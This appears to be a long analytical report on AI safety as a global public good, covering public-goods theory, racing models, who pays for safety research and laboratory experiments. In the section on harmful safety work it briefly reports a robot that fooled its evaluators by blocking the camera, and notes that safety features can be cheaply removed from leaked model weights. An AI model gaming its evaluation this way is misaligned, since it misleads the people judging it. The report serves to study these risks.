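# AI safety as a global public good, and which future scenarios get researchers' effort

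## Public goods, AI safety research and the argument in outline

AI safety research is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it is technical, and some concerns governance, meaning the laws, agreements and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Much of this research benefits everyone once it exists, whoever paid for it. Economists call such goods public goods and predict that people will supply too little of them.

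The prediction bears on every AI safety researcher's choice of which futures to prepare for. Nobody knows how AI will develop, and work that would help greatly in one future may be useless in another. If the benefits of the work go to everyone, there is a case for researchers to find out which futures the world's combined effort leaves uncovered and work on those they are best placed to address, instead of following the obvious policy of preparing for the future they expect.

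### Public goods

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop non-payers from benefiting. Street lighting is an example, because a pedestrian uses up none of the light and a town has no practical way to light the pavement only for people who paid their taxes.

Economists usually credit the modern theory of public goods to Paul Samuelson. In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), he described goods that one person can consume without leaving less for others, a property called non-rivalry. The usual definition today adds non-excludability, and the two properties together sort goods into four kinds. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give an international example of each kind, and the table pairs each with a household example.

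| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread; internationally, an oil reserve that crosses a border | Common resource: the fish in a village lake; internationally, ocean fish stocks |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: encrypted pay television; internationally, satellite networks | Public good: street lighting; internationally, a stable climate |

Few goods fit their category perfectly, and owners can move a good from one category to another. Television is a public good when anyone with an aerial can watch it, but it becomes a club good once the broadcaster encrypts the signal and sells decoders. Knowledge can change category too, since a company can publish a result for everyone or keep it in its private files.

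A public good benefits even people who did not pay for it, so each person has a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay. If enough people free-ride, they end up with less of the good than they would all have chosen if they could have committed one another to paying. Within a country, the government can require people to pay through taxes.

A global public good is a public good whose benefits reach most of the world, and no world government exists to pay for it. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, concluded that countries therefore supply such goods only in part or not at all. Its examples were cutting carbon emissions, eradicating diseases and reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The shortfall is worse for some goods than for others, since one rich country might deflect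 an asteroid for its own sake, but no country can stabilise the climate alone.

A commenter from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, made a rough calculation of how large the shortfall could be for existential risk, beneath the forum post *Effective altruism and free riding*. By a common estimate, Americans value a statistical life at about $5 million. Cutting the chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points is then worth about $5,000 to each of them, or roughly $1.5 trillion to the whole country. Yet no American can buy that cut for $5,000, and each would benefit if others paid for it. The commenter also reports that the philosopher Will MacAskill took the calculation as a sign that efforts to reduce existential risk achieve less than they seem to, perhaps because the risk is smaller than people who study it believe. The gap between what people would pay and what they do pay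 is therefore consistent with free-riding but does not prove it.

### Safety research and the futures it prepares for

One long-standing technical problem, called value-loading, is how to give an AI system aims that its makers would endorse on reflection, including in situations they did not foresee. In governance, AI Impacts suggested a treaty under which the countries able to build AI far beyond human ability would have to take safety measures and spread the benefits fairly. Someone would have to work out what such a treaty should require and how its members could check on one another.

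Suppose a researcher solves value-loading and publishes the method. A hundred laboratories can use it as easily as one, and even people who have never heard of it face less danger, but the researcher's employer paid for all of the work. Blomquist and colleagues write that markets may supply too little safety because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefits. They expect countries and research institutions to be tempted to underspend as well, since each can benefit from what others spend.

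What a researcher should study depends partly on what lies ahead. A scenario is a description of how the future of AI could go, specific enough to show what work would help. "AI turns out badly" is too vague to count. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a world in which AI takes over all the work of AI research and development by the end of 2027. In that world, one of today's leading American laboratories very probably builds the first AI able to transform society. Software improvements make AI more capable quickly, which increases the danger that one company or government gains a decisive lead over everyone else. Governments use little AI, the United States has made no major public investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement exists. Safety methods that a present-day laboratory could adopt quickly would be valuable in this scenario,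 while a treaty needing ten years of diplomacy would arrive too late.

If the same event happens in 2035 instead, different work becomes useful. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *Broad Timelines* that by then different companies may lead, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and mass unemployment may have transformed what regulation voters will accept. Plans tailored to today's companies and officials would be less useful, and slow projects such as founding a research field would have time to produce results.

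A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim or scenario. Ord's credence that AI will transform the world within five years is about one in five. Greenblatt, replying beneath the essay, puts the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about one in two. They are forecasting slightly different events, but their credences are so far apart that they would plan for different futures if credence were all that mattered.

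Skill matters as well, through what trade economists call comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if, of everyone who could do it, they would give up the least other valuable work. They need not be the best at it. A lawyer may type faster than her assistant, but the assistant should do the typing because it would take the lawyer away from legal work that the assistant can't do. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* applies the idea to job seekers who share an aim, recommending that they consider how best to spread all the candidates over all the openings and that each help move the group towards that arrangement.

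### The argument in three steps

In these terms the case for looking at what others leave uncovered runs as follows:

1. Everyone shares the benefits of safety research, so what counts is the world's total effort, whoever makes it.
2. The value of one person's work therefore depends on what others already cover in each possible future.
3. So a person should weigh their credence in a scenario against how neglected it is and how well their skills suit it.

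The argument combines ideas from three sources, and none of them contains it in full. Blomquist and colleagues supply the premise about public goods, but they apply it to international cooperation, not to a researcher choosing a project. The commenter from 80,000 Hours supplies the general method, which is to ask how the whole world would ideally divide its effort, find what falls furthest short of that ideal, and favour the areas where you have a comparative advantage. That comment is about choosing between causes, such as existential risk and global poverty, and does not discuss scenarios within AI. Ord does discuss them, and he treats an individual's work as a contribution to "humanity's portfolio", but he does not derive this from the theory of public goods.

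Each step can be doubted, and a reader may accept one while rejecting the next.

The claim that total effort is what counts seems almost to follow from the definition of a public good, since a method that reduces the danger to everyone does so whether its inventor works in London or Beijing. The theory also gives a reason to expect gaps in research that do not close by themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that prices in the housing market lead builders to put up more of the homes people most want. No price rises when an AI scenario goes unstudied, so somebody has to notice the gap and choose to fill it. This argument assumes a researcher who cares about the outcome for the world. Someone who wants only credit, or a safer product for one firm, has no reason to consider what strangers are working on.

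The argument also assumes that the research is a public good, and some of it may not be. Blomquist and colleagues warn that certain safety measures also advance what AI can do, which gives developers a private motive to pay for them and governments a motive to stop them spreading. Total effort is also not always the right measure. AI Impacts classed the technical problems, taken by themselves, with goods whose supply depends on the single best attempt. On that view, many middling attempts may achieve very little.

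Ord's advice to two audiences shows most clearly how the choice of work depends on what others cover. He urges governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for AI that arrives soon. He gives nearly the opposite advice to people already working to make the arrival of advanced AI go well, because he suspects that they lean so heavily towards early arrival that they neglect projects needing five years or more. His forecast is the same in both cases, and his recommendations differ only because the existing spread of work differs. Ord concedes that the full spread of work is hard to know. This is a serious difficulty for anyone acting on this step, because a researcher can mistake a gap in her own reading for a gap in the field.

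The other difficulty is that people respond to one another. 80,000 Hours uses the term "single-player" thinking for choosing the best action as if everyone else's actions were fixed. Their example is a research institute that is $100,000 short. A donor who fills the gap shouldn't claim the whole benefit, because other donors would probably have filled it in time. But the gift still does some good, since it frees those donors to pay for something else. The same applies to a researcher who takes up a neglected scenario that a colleague was about to take up.

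The forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a more troubling version, in which safety effort behaves like a thermostat. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public aware of risk, and that awareness leads to safety effort. The effort reduces the warning signs, so awareness fades and effort falls. Effort then settles at a level that seems adequate given the visible warnings but may be far too low for the actual danger. If this is right, a researcher whose work removes a visible warning may cause others to do less, and total safety effort may hardly grow. The mechanism is plausible for faults the public can observe, but it applies less to dangers that give no early sign, because successful work on them removes no warning.

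When people weigh credence against neglect and skill, they may find that they can do the most good by working on a future they do not expect. An extra researcher can be more useful on a scenario with a one in ten chance of happening than on a likelier one that hundreds already study. Credence still matters, because preparing for a future with almost no chance of happening is unlikely to help anyone. Skill can also be a reason to work on a less likely scenario. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that many people in the field are junior and will have more influence if advanced AI comes late, and that some work, such as building a movement or certain international agreements, cannot succeed quickly however much effort goes into it. Someone suited to that kind of work who expects advanced AI soon may have little to offer in the scenario they think most likely.

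Looking for what others neglect can be a way of free-riding. *Effective altruism and free riding* makes this charge against effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for how to do the most good. According to the paper, the movement's standard advice is to leave a widely valued cause such as climate change to those already supporting it and to put one's own effort into what one's own values rank higher. If everybody did so, causes that many people value a little would get too little support. The charge mostly doesn't apply among researchers who want the same outcome, because leaving a well-covered scenario to colleagues is then a division of labour. But it does apply when researchers disagree about what a good outcome would be.

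Greenblatt objects to Ord on more practical grounds. He thinks most people should work on early arrival, even after allowing for the neglect of later scenarios, partly because early-arrival futures are riskier and easier to plan for. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and work aimed at late arrival to transfer less well. If he is right, a count of the people who say they are preparing for 2027 understates how well the later scenarios are covered.

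## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

People use "AI safety" to mean methods, data, tests and agreements, and also the protection they hope to get from them. Only some of these are public goods. Public goods also differ in what their supply depends on, which matters to anyone deciding what to work on, because the world's total effort is the right measure of supply for only some of them.

### Five supply types

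In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett divided global public goods into five types according to what determines their supply. The table condenses his comparison, which AI Impacts reproduced in its 2016 article.

| Supply type | What the supply depends on | Example | Must countries share costs? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Deflecting an asteroid | Only if they act together | Not normally |
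| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating polio | Sometimes | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Yes, with richer countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | A common standard for measuring time | No | No, once enough countries take part |

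Deflecting an asteroid takes one rocket that is powerful enough, and a dozen weak ones can't replace it. Eradicating polio depends on every country, because the virus can spread again from anywhere it survives. More spending in countries that have already eliminated it therefore achieves little. Cuts in carbon emissions add up across countries. Refraining from an action costs no money, but a country may gain by breaking its promise to refrain. A country that abandons a common standard, by contrast, mostly inconveniences itself.

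AI Impacts applied these types to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability. It classed solving the technical problems as a single-best-effort good, which one country will often find worth providing alone. It therefore expected governments to make a substantial attempt at this, as long as they were not racing one another.

AI Impacts was more worried about who would get the benefits of superintelligence. A government that controlled the first superintelligence could give it values that favour its own citizens or political allies, or could command it directly. Everyone else would depend on that government choosing not to, which makes this a mutual restraint good. Fear of losing out could also start a race in which countries put speed before safety, so a failure of restraint would damage the technical work too. AI Impacts cited the taboo on nuclear weapons as a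 hopeful precedent. No country has used them in war since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage. AI Impacts thought a similar taboo could form against capturing the benefits of superintelligence if every country able to build it understood the danger.

This analysis assumes that governments lead the development of superintelligence. AI Impacts stated this assumption, which it made because Barrett's types concern governments' incentives, and acknowledged that the technology industry was in the lead. Companies still lead today, which weakens the optimistic half of the analysis. A government has some reason to pay for a method that protects its whole population, but a company bears only its own losses, which can't exceed what it owns. One excellent effort might be enough to solve a technical problem, but no company may have enough reason to make it.

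Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety among three of Barrett's types. They classify breakthroughs such as better formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) as single best effort. They classify shared standards for assessing safety as aggregate effort, because developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules, and basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.

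The two classifications are compatible because one applies to discovering safety methods and the other to using them. One team can discover a method, but every developer of a dangerous system has to use it. Suppose there are ten developers. Nine have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, one careless developer has a 10% chance, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 18%. If the nine careful developers halve their risk, it falls to about 14%. If the careless developer instead reduces its risk to 1%, it falls below 10%. A researcher who improves the best available method therefore supplies a different good from one who gets the worst developer to adopt existing methods, and total effort is a poor measure of either.

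### What people have meant by the phrase

The report by Blomquist and colleagues, published in March 2025, is the longest attempt to work out which parts of AI safety are public goods. Its sixteen authors come from institutions in several countries, including the United States, Britain and China. They separate the core good, AI systems that are safe and under control, from the tools for achieving it, and compare the core good to clean air. Among the tools, they see strong public-good features in open-source tests, safety protocols and incident-response procedures, since many organisations can use these without depleting them. They leave open whether scientific understanding is a public good in its own right or another tool.

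Some of what safety work needs is not a public good. Computing power, research funding and specialist staff are rival and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues state. A researcher who takes a job at one laboratory, for example, is no longer available to another. The expertise needed to put a safety procedure into practice may also be scarce, even when anyone can read the procedure.

The report also lists difficulties with using the label in politics. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and governments able to build the most advanced AI may find it easier to avoid theirs. Developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier set up by richer countries. A similar complaint arose in climate negotiations, and governments responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share an obligation but do not all carry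 the same burden. Companies may also invest less in safety research if others expect them to pay for it and then give away the results.

These are reasons to draw up policy carefully, but they don't show that the classification is wrong. A stable climate is a public good even though countries quarrel over who should pay for it. The worry about private investment is that a law forcing companies to share their research might change their incentives, which calling the research a public good does not do.

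The best-known use of the phrase is looser. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together AI scientists from China and the West. IDAIS held its third meeting in Venice on 6–8 September 2024. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that loss of human control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the global nature of these risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

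The participants do not mention rivalry or excludability. Blomquist and colleagues interpret them as claiming that safety protocols and verification methods are themselves the public goods. The wording supports a simpler reading, in which the shared good is protection from catastrophe and the protocols are a means of achieving it. On either reading, the participants were mainly arguing for cooperation. They asked governments to treat safety as an area of joint academic and technical work, separate from their competition over what AI can do.

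The participants' three proposals would supply different types of good. The first is for countries to agree on minimum measures, such as registering models and reporting incidents, which addresses the weakest link. The participants suggest making market access conditional on compliance, which would help with enforcement, a problem Barrett found difficult for goods of this type. The second would require developers to make a convincing case that an advanced system is safe before deploying it. Countries would also recognise one another's frameworks, which is partly a matter of coordination. The third is a set of international funds for safety research and for ways to verify developers' claims about their systems. Accounts of the scale differ. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, quotes an eventual target of a third of AI research and development, while another copy of the statement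 has only "a significant fraction".

Other groups have used nearly the same words to mean something else. Blomquist and colleagues point to the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy experts signed in the same month to promote AI itself as a global public good, with an emphasis on shared scientific understanding of it. People who agree on the phrase may therefore want to fund quite different things.

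### Testing five items

It is clearer to apply the two tests, rivalry and excludability, to one item at a time.

| Item | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | No | No | Public good |
| An unpublished alignment method | No | Yes | Club good |
| Safety training data | No | Until someone publishes them | Club good, then public good |
| An evaluation service | Yes | Yes | Private good |
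| The absence of a catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

**A published alignment method.** *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. One published method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Any number of laboratories can use RLHF at once, and its inventors cannot withdraw it. *Position* (2025), a paper on making laboratories release small versions of their models, recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that because others can copy an invention, private investors put less into inventing than society would like.

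The incentive problem is probably worst for exploratory work. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), such research tends to benefit many people who don't pay for it, and most of the cost comes before anyone can use the results. A small improvement to one company's product has fewer of these features, so the company has more reason to pay for it.

A small laboratory may be free to use a published safety method but unable to afford the computers it runs on. The method is still non-rival, even though the computers are rival. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that an open licence does little for people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run an AI system.

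An unpublished alignment method is non-rival, because ten teams inside a company can use it as easily as one, but it is excludable, because the company decides who sees it. Economists would class it as a club good, even if only that company has access. Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary, because AI researchers have usually shared their findings openly and ideas eventually spread, but that doesn't help a competitor that needs the method this year.

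Researchers can also keep findings secret on purpose. Guest and colleagues suggest that they consider sharing some findings only with people who build safeguards, if those findings could help others build more dangerous systems. The paper adds that restricting access will often be a mistake, since outsiders cannot check or improve work they cannot see.

**Safety training data.** Some data make models safer, such as records of which answers people judge less harmful. Copying these records leaves the original intact, but a company can keep them on its own servers. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, note that such data are often extremely expensive to produce, which tempts developers to free-ride. They propose a public body that would hold training data in trust for the public, and would pay for safety data and publish them. They acknowledge that the strength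 of the temptation depends on the developers' customers. If customers reliably left companies whose products proved unsafe, developers would have a private reason to buy the data.

Test questions, by contrast, need to be kept out of training data. A model that has trained on them may do well because it has seen the answers, and its score is then no longer informative. One developer's use can therefore spoil the questions for others, which is a form of rivalry. Chan and colleagues propose that the trust keep important test questions out of the training data it supplies.

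A service that tests companies' AI models for dangerous behaviour before release is a private good in the economist's sense, even if a government or charity employs the testers. Time the specialists spend on one model is unavailable for others, and they can turn clients away. Their written procedure and findings can still be public goods if they publish them.

Auditing is a private service, so a market for it can exist, but that market may not give the public what it needs. Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors because such auditors have less reason than the developer to conclude that a system is safe. This advantage shrinks if the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next time.

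**The absence of a worldwide catastrophe** is a public good. One person's survival does not use up anybody else's, and nobody can arrange for the catastrophe to spare only the people who paid to prevent it. This holds even if every means of prevention is private, because the kind of good depends on who can enjoy it, not on what went into producing it. Suppose a company keeps its safety method secret, buys its own chips and hires its own evaluators. If its AI stays under control as a result, a farmer in Peru who has never heard of the company is as safe from that AI as the shareholders are.

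A company can sell safety evaluations and license its safety methods, but it cannot charge everyone they protect. Markets may therefore still produce too little safety, even if every ingredient of safety can be sold. Secrecy can make this worse, because a method that one company keeps to itself does not protect people from a competitor's AI. The argument is weaker for smaller harms. If a faulty system would hurt only its customers, the company can charge them for a more reliable one, so it has good reason to build it.

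### When safety work does harm

"Good" is a technical term here, so something can be non-rival and non-excludable but still make the world more dangerous. Guest and colleagues examine several ways alignment work could increase danger.

Safety work can make AI more capable. RLHF helps a model refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model more useful, which brings in revenue that the developer can spend on building a more powerful one. One group that increased the amount of text a model can handle credited interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model, with inspiring the advance. A researcher who mainly wants to make AI more powerful may also describe the project as safety work to get funding.

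Guest and colleagues reply that funders acting in the public interest should favour work that greatly reduces large risks relative to the usefulness it adds. Examples are detecting when a system behaves in unfamiliar ways, and deliberately creating small misaligned models to study them. Companies have less reason to pay for such work, so it is more likely to be neglected, and it does less to speed up AI. Guest and colleagues also doubt that accidental insights into making AI more capable matter much when so many people are pursuing that goal on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that some safety advances offer little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that rivals Boeing and Airbus share.

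The reply is persuasive when people can tell the two kinds of work apart, but often they can't. Some reviewers of Guest and colleagues' paper disagreed with its examples. Blomquist and colleagues list interpretability tools as work that can be credibly separated from advances in capability, but elsewhere they use interpretability as an example of how the two are entangled. A funder who relies on the label "safety" will probably pay for a lot of ordinary AI development.

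**Safety work can make a reckless developer willing to deploy.** Suppose deploying a system would earn its developer $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost the developer $5 billion. A self-interested developer deploys once the chance of catastrophe falls below 20%. Suppose also that society, including the developer, would gain $2 billion from deployment and lose $200 billion in a catastrophe. Society gains only if the chance is below 1%. Safety work that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% then does harm, because the developer deploys a system it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds a "dangerous valley".

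Further safety work would move the system out of the valley, so the objection applies only to work that stops halfway. It also assumes that the danger would otherwise have deterred the developer. If the developer was going to deploy at 30% anyway, the same work prevents a great deal of expected harm. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a deployment, and security strong enough to stop reckless people from stealing advanced models. Both would narrow the valley by making the decision depend less on one developer's own calculations.

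A developer may also deploy a system because safety work has made it look safer than it is. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to pick up an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. They suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft did not use existing techniques to make its Bing chatbot less erratic, since the chatbot's behavior warned the public and did little harm. Their remedies include outside audits, telling people whether a method is likely to work on more capable systems, and releasing models in a way that lets the developer withdraw or change them later.

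**Safety work can help a bad principal.** The principal is the person or organisation whose intentions an AI system follows. A dictatorship could use an AI system for mass surveillance, and alignment would make the system more useful to the government and less likely to harm it by accident. Publishing a safety method adds to the problem, because the researcher can no longer withhold it from such a government.

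The objection does not apply when the would-be criminal is a customer and the developer wants to prevent the crime, because better alignment with the developer then makes the system more likely to refuse. But this protection disappears if the criminal obtains the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Guest and colleagues reported in 2023 that someone with a language model's weights could largely remove its safety features for a few hundred dollars. They recommend guarding the weights of the most powerful models and keeping malicious actors away from the large computing clusters they would need to build their own.

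Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall, as long as funders take precautions, but this is a judgement and they do not estimate the size of the harms. Their precautions are least convincing when the bad principal is a powerful government, which can build its own clusters and issue its own licences. A better alignment method does not reduce this danger, which AI Impacts classed under mutual restraint. Barrett's tools for mutual restraint are treaties, norms and customary law.

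## Who pays for shared safety: models and laboratory experiments

Suppose ten AI developers can each buy one unit of safety research, which costs the buyer 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of the ten, including the buyer. A purchase brings the group 3, but the buyer spends 1 to get 0.3, so nobody buys. If all ten bought a unit, each would pay 1 and receive 3, but any one of them could still gain 0.7 by not paying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

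If an eleventh developer joins, large enough for a unit to be worth 1.2 to it alone, it will buy one for its own sake, and the other ten will benefit without paying. But it will still buy too few. If each further unit is worth 10% less than the one before, the large developer will stop after two, because a third would be worth only 0.97 to it. For the eleven together, every unit up to the fourteenth is worth more than it costs.

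The calculation changes when safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the least careful developer. If ten developers each avoid disaster with an independent probability of 0.95, all ten avoid it with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. For the group to reach 0.95, each developer has to cut its own chance of failure from one in 20 to about one in 200.

How much a developer's precautions help also depends on the other developers. Removing its own 5% risk adds nearly five percentage points to the group's chance of safety if the other nine each have a 99.5% chance of being safe, but only about a hundredth of a point if they each have a 50% chance. A developer might therefore pay for precautions if it trusted its rivals to do the same. In the first example, trust doesn't help, because a developer saves 0.7 by free-riding however reliable the others are.

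### Racing to be first

This arithmetic leaves out what developers gain by beating one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes that gain in a simple model that later work on AI races often cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

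A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ sets how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The easiest case is the one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

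- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster.

The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Because both teams cut safety equally, each still wins half the time, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

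The other two cases give the teams more information. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams and a larger number of teams both increase the danger here. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and when capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead.

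Adding teams can also make a race safer. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in unusual conditions. They also recommend building trust between teams and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners gives little advantage.

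The finding about information depends on each team choosing its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. They wrote the paper soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up.

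In this model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability AI can reach without danger, rises at a fixed speed between these two. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk rises or stays the same as that firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls, by less, as its rival's capability grows.

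Whether the two firms race depends on how dangerous it is to advance past the safety threshold. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. Under restraint, a firm that is far enough ahead pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up, and firms that reach the threshold together advance no faster than it does. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so firms in the same circumstances may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

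Firms may hold back only when the danger is high. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race, and the safety threshold rises at half of racing speed. Keeping pace with safety would cost the firms five percentage points of growth a year, so it is worthwhile for them only if racing carries a yearly disaster risk of about 5% or more. At 4%, they would earn more by racing, even if they could bind each other to a slower pace. Yet a 4% yearly risk adds up to more than an even chance of disaster within 20 years. The firms accept that risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that they would hold back more readily if they also counted society's losses. An agreement between developers can therefore solve the rivalry problem and still leave the public exposed to a high risk of disaster.

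Secrecy makes restraint harder in this later model. If a firm can hide its progress for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so abandoning restraint becomes more tempting. In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cannot respond to one another at all, so knowing about a close rival only tempts them to cut safety. Real developers revise their plans often, so the later model seems a better guide to ordinary competition. The earlier model may fit a final sprint in which nobody has time to react.

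Neither model explains who would pay for safety research. In the first, safety means a team's own precautions, which do nothing for anyone else's AI. In the second, the threshold rises without anybody paying for it. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint, since firms then give up less growth by waiting, which is a reason for outsiders to fund research. But a race is still possible even when safety progress is almost as fast as racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, also takes the speed of safety learning as given, and suggests, as a natural extension, letting the players choose how much to invest in it.

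*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This agrees with most of the results in *Racing to the Precipice* on the number of teams.

### Whether one country would pay for itself

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. This analysis compares a policy's cost with what the people it affects would pay for its benefits. They offer it as an alternative to longtermism, the view that effects on future generations should weigh very heavily in today's decisions. They think a democratic government cannot base its policy on the longtermist argument,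 because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now to reduce the risk of extinction. They think the interests of the present generation are enough to justify much higher spending.

The size of the payer matters a great deal in a calculation of this kind. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and slightly reduces the chance that everybody dies, and that a statistical life is valued at $5 million, the figure used in the American estimate near the start of this report.

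| Who pays | What it stands to lose | Cut in risk needed to justify $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A country of 300 million people | $1,500 trillion | 1 in 150,000 |
| A country of 5 million people | $25 trillion | 1 in 2,500 |
| A company worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 in 100 |

A very large country, like the eleventh developer, can gain by paying even if nobody else does. The company needs a cut in risk 1,500 times as large to justify the same programme. If Shulman and Thornley are right, free-riding between countries cannot fully explain why a large government spends little on preventing catastrophes. Its officials may also think the risk is small, doubt that money would reduce it, or expect little credit from voters for preventing a disaster.

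The argument doesn't remove the shortfall. A country of 300 million that considers only its own citizens ignores about 96% of the people its spending protects, so it will stop spending too early, as the large developer did after two units. It also has to believe that the programme works, though nobody can measure a risk reduction as small as one in 150,000. The argument is weaker for weakest-link goods, because money spent at home does little about a careless developer abroad.

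Governments may also want to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to choose the moratorium. The choice depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. Suppose two evenly matched countries value a safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but its victory then has a 15% chance of ending in disaster. If coming second safely is worth 0.8, pausing has an expected value of 0.90 and racing about 0.84, so the country pauses. If coming second safely is worth only 0.2, the expected value of pausing falls to 0.60 and that of racing to about 0.66, so the country races.

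The argument from national self-interest is stronger for funding safety research than for slowing down, because safety research helps a country whoever wins the AI race. The self-interest argument for slowing down works only if each government thinks it could live with the other's victory.

### Experiments on shared dangers

Laboratory games show how people respond to these incentives when real money is at stake. Researchers designed most of the relevant games with climate change in mind, but the same structure fits other problems in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a loss that would fall on everyone.

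Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced this design in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each member of a group of six started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%.

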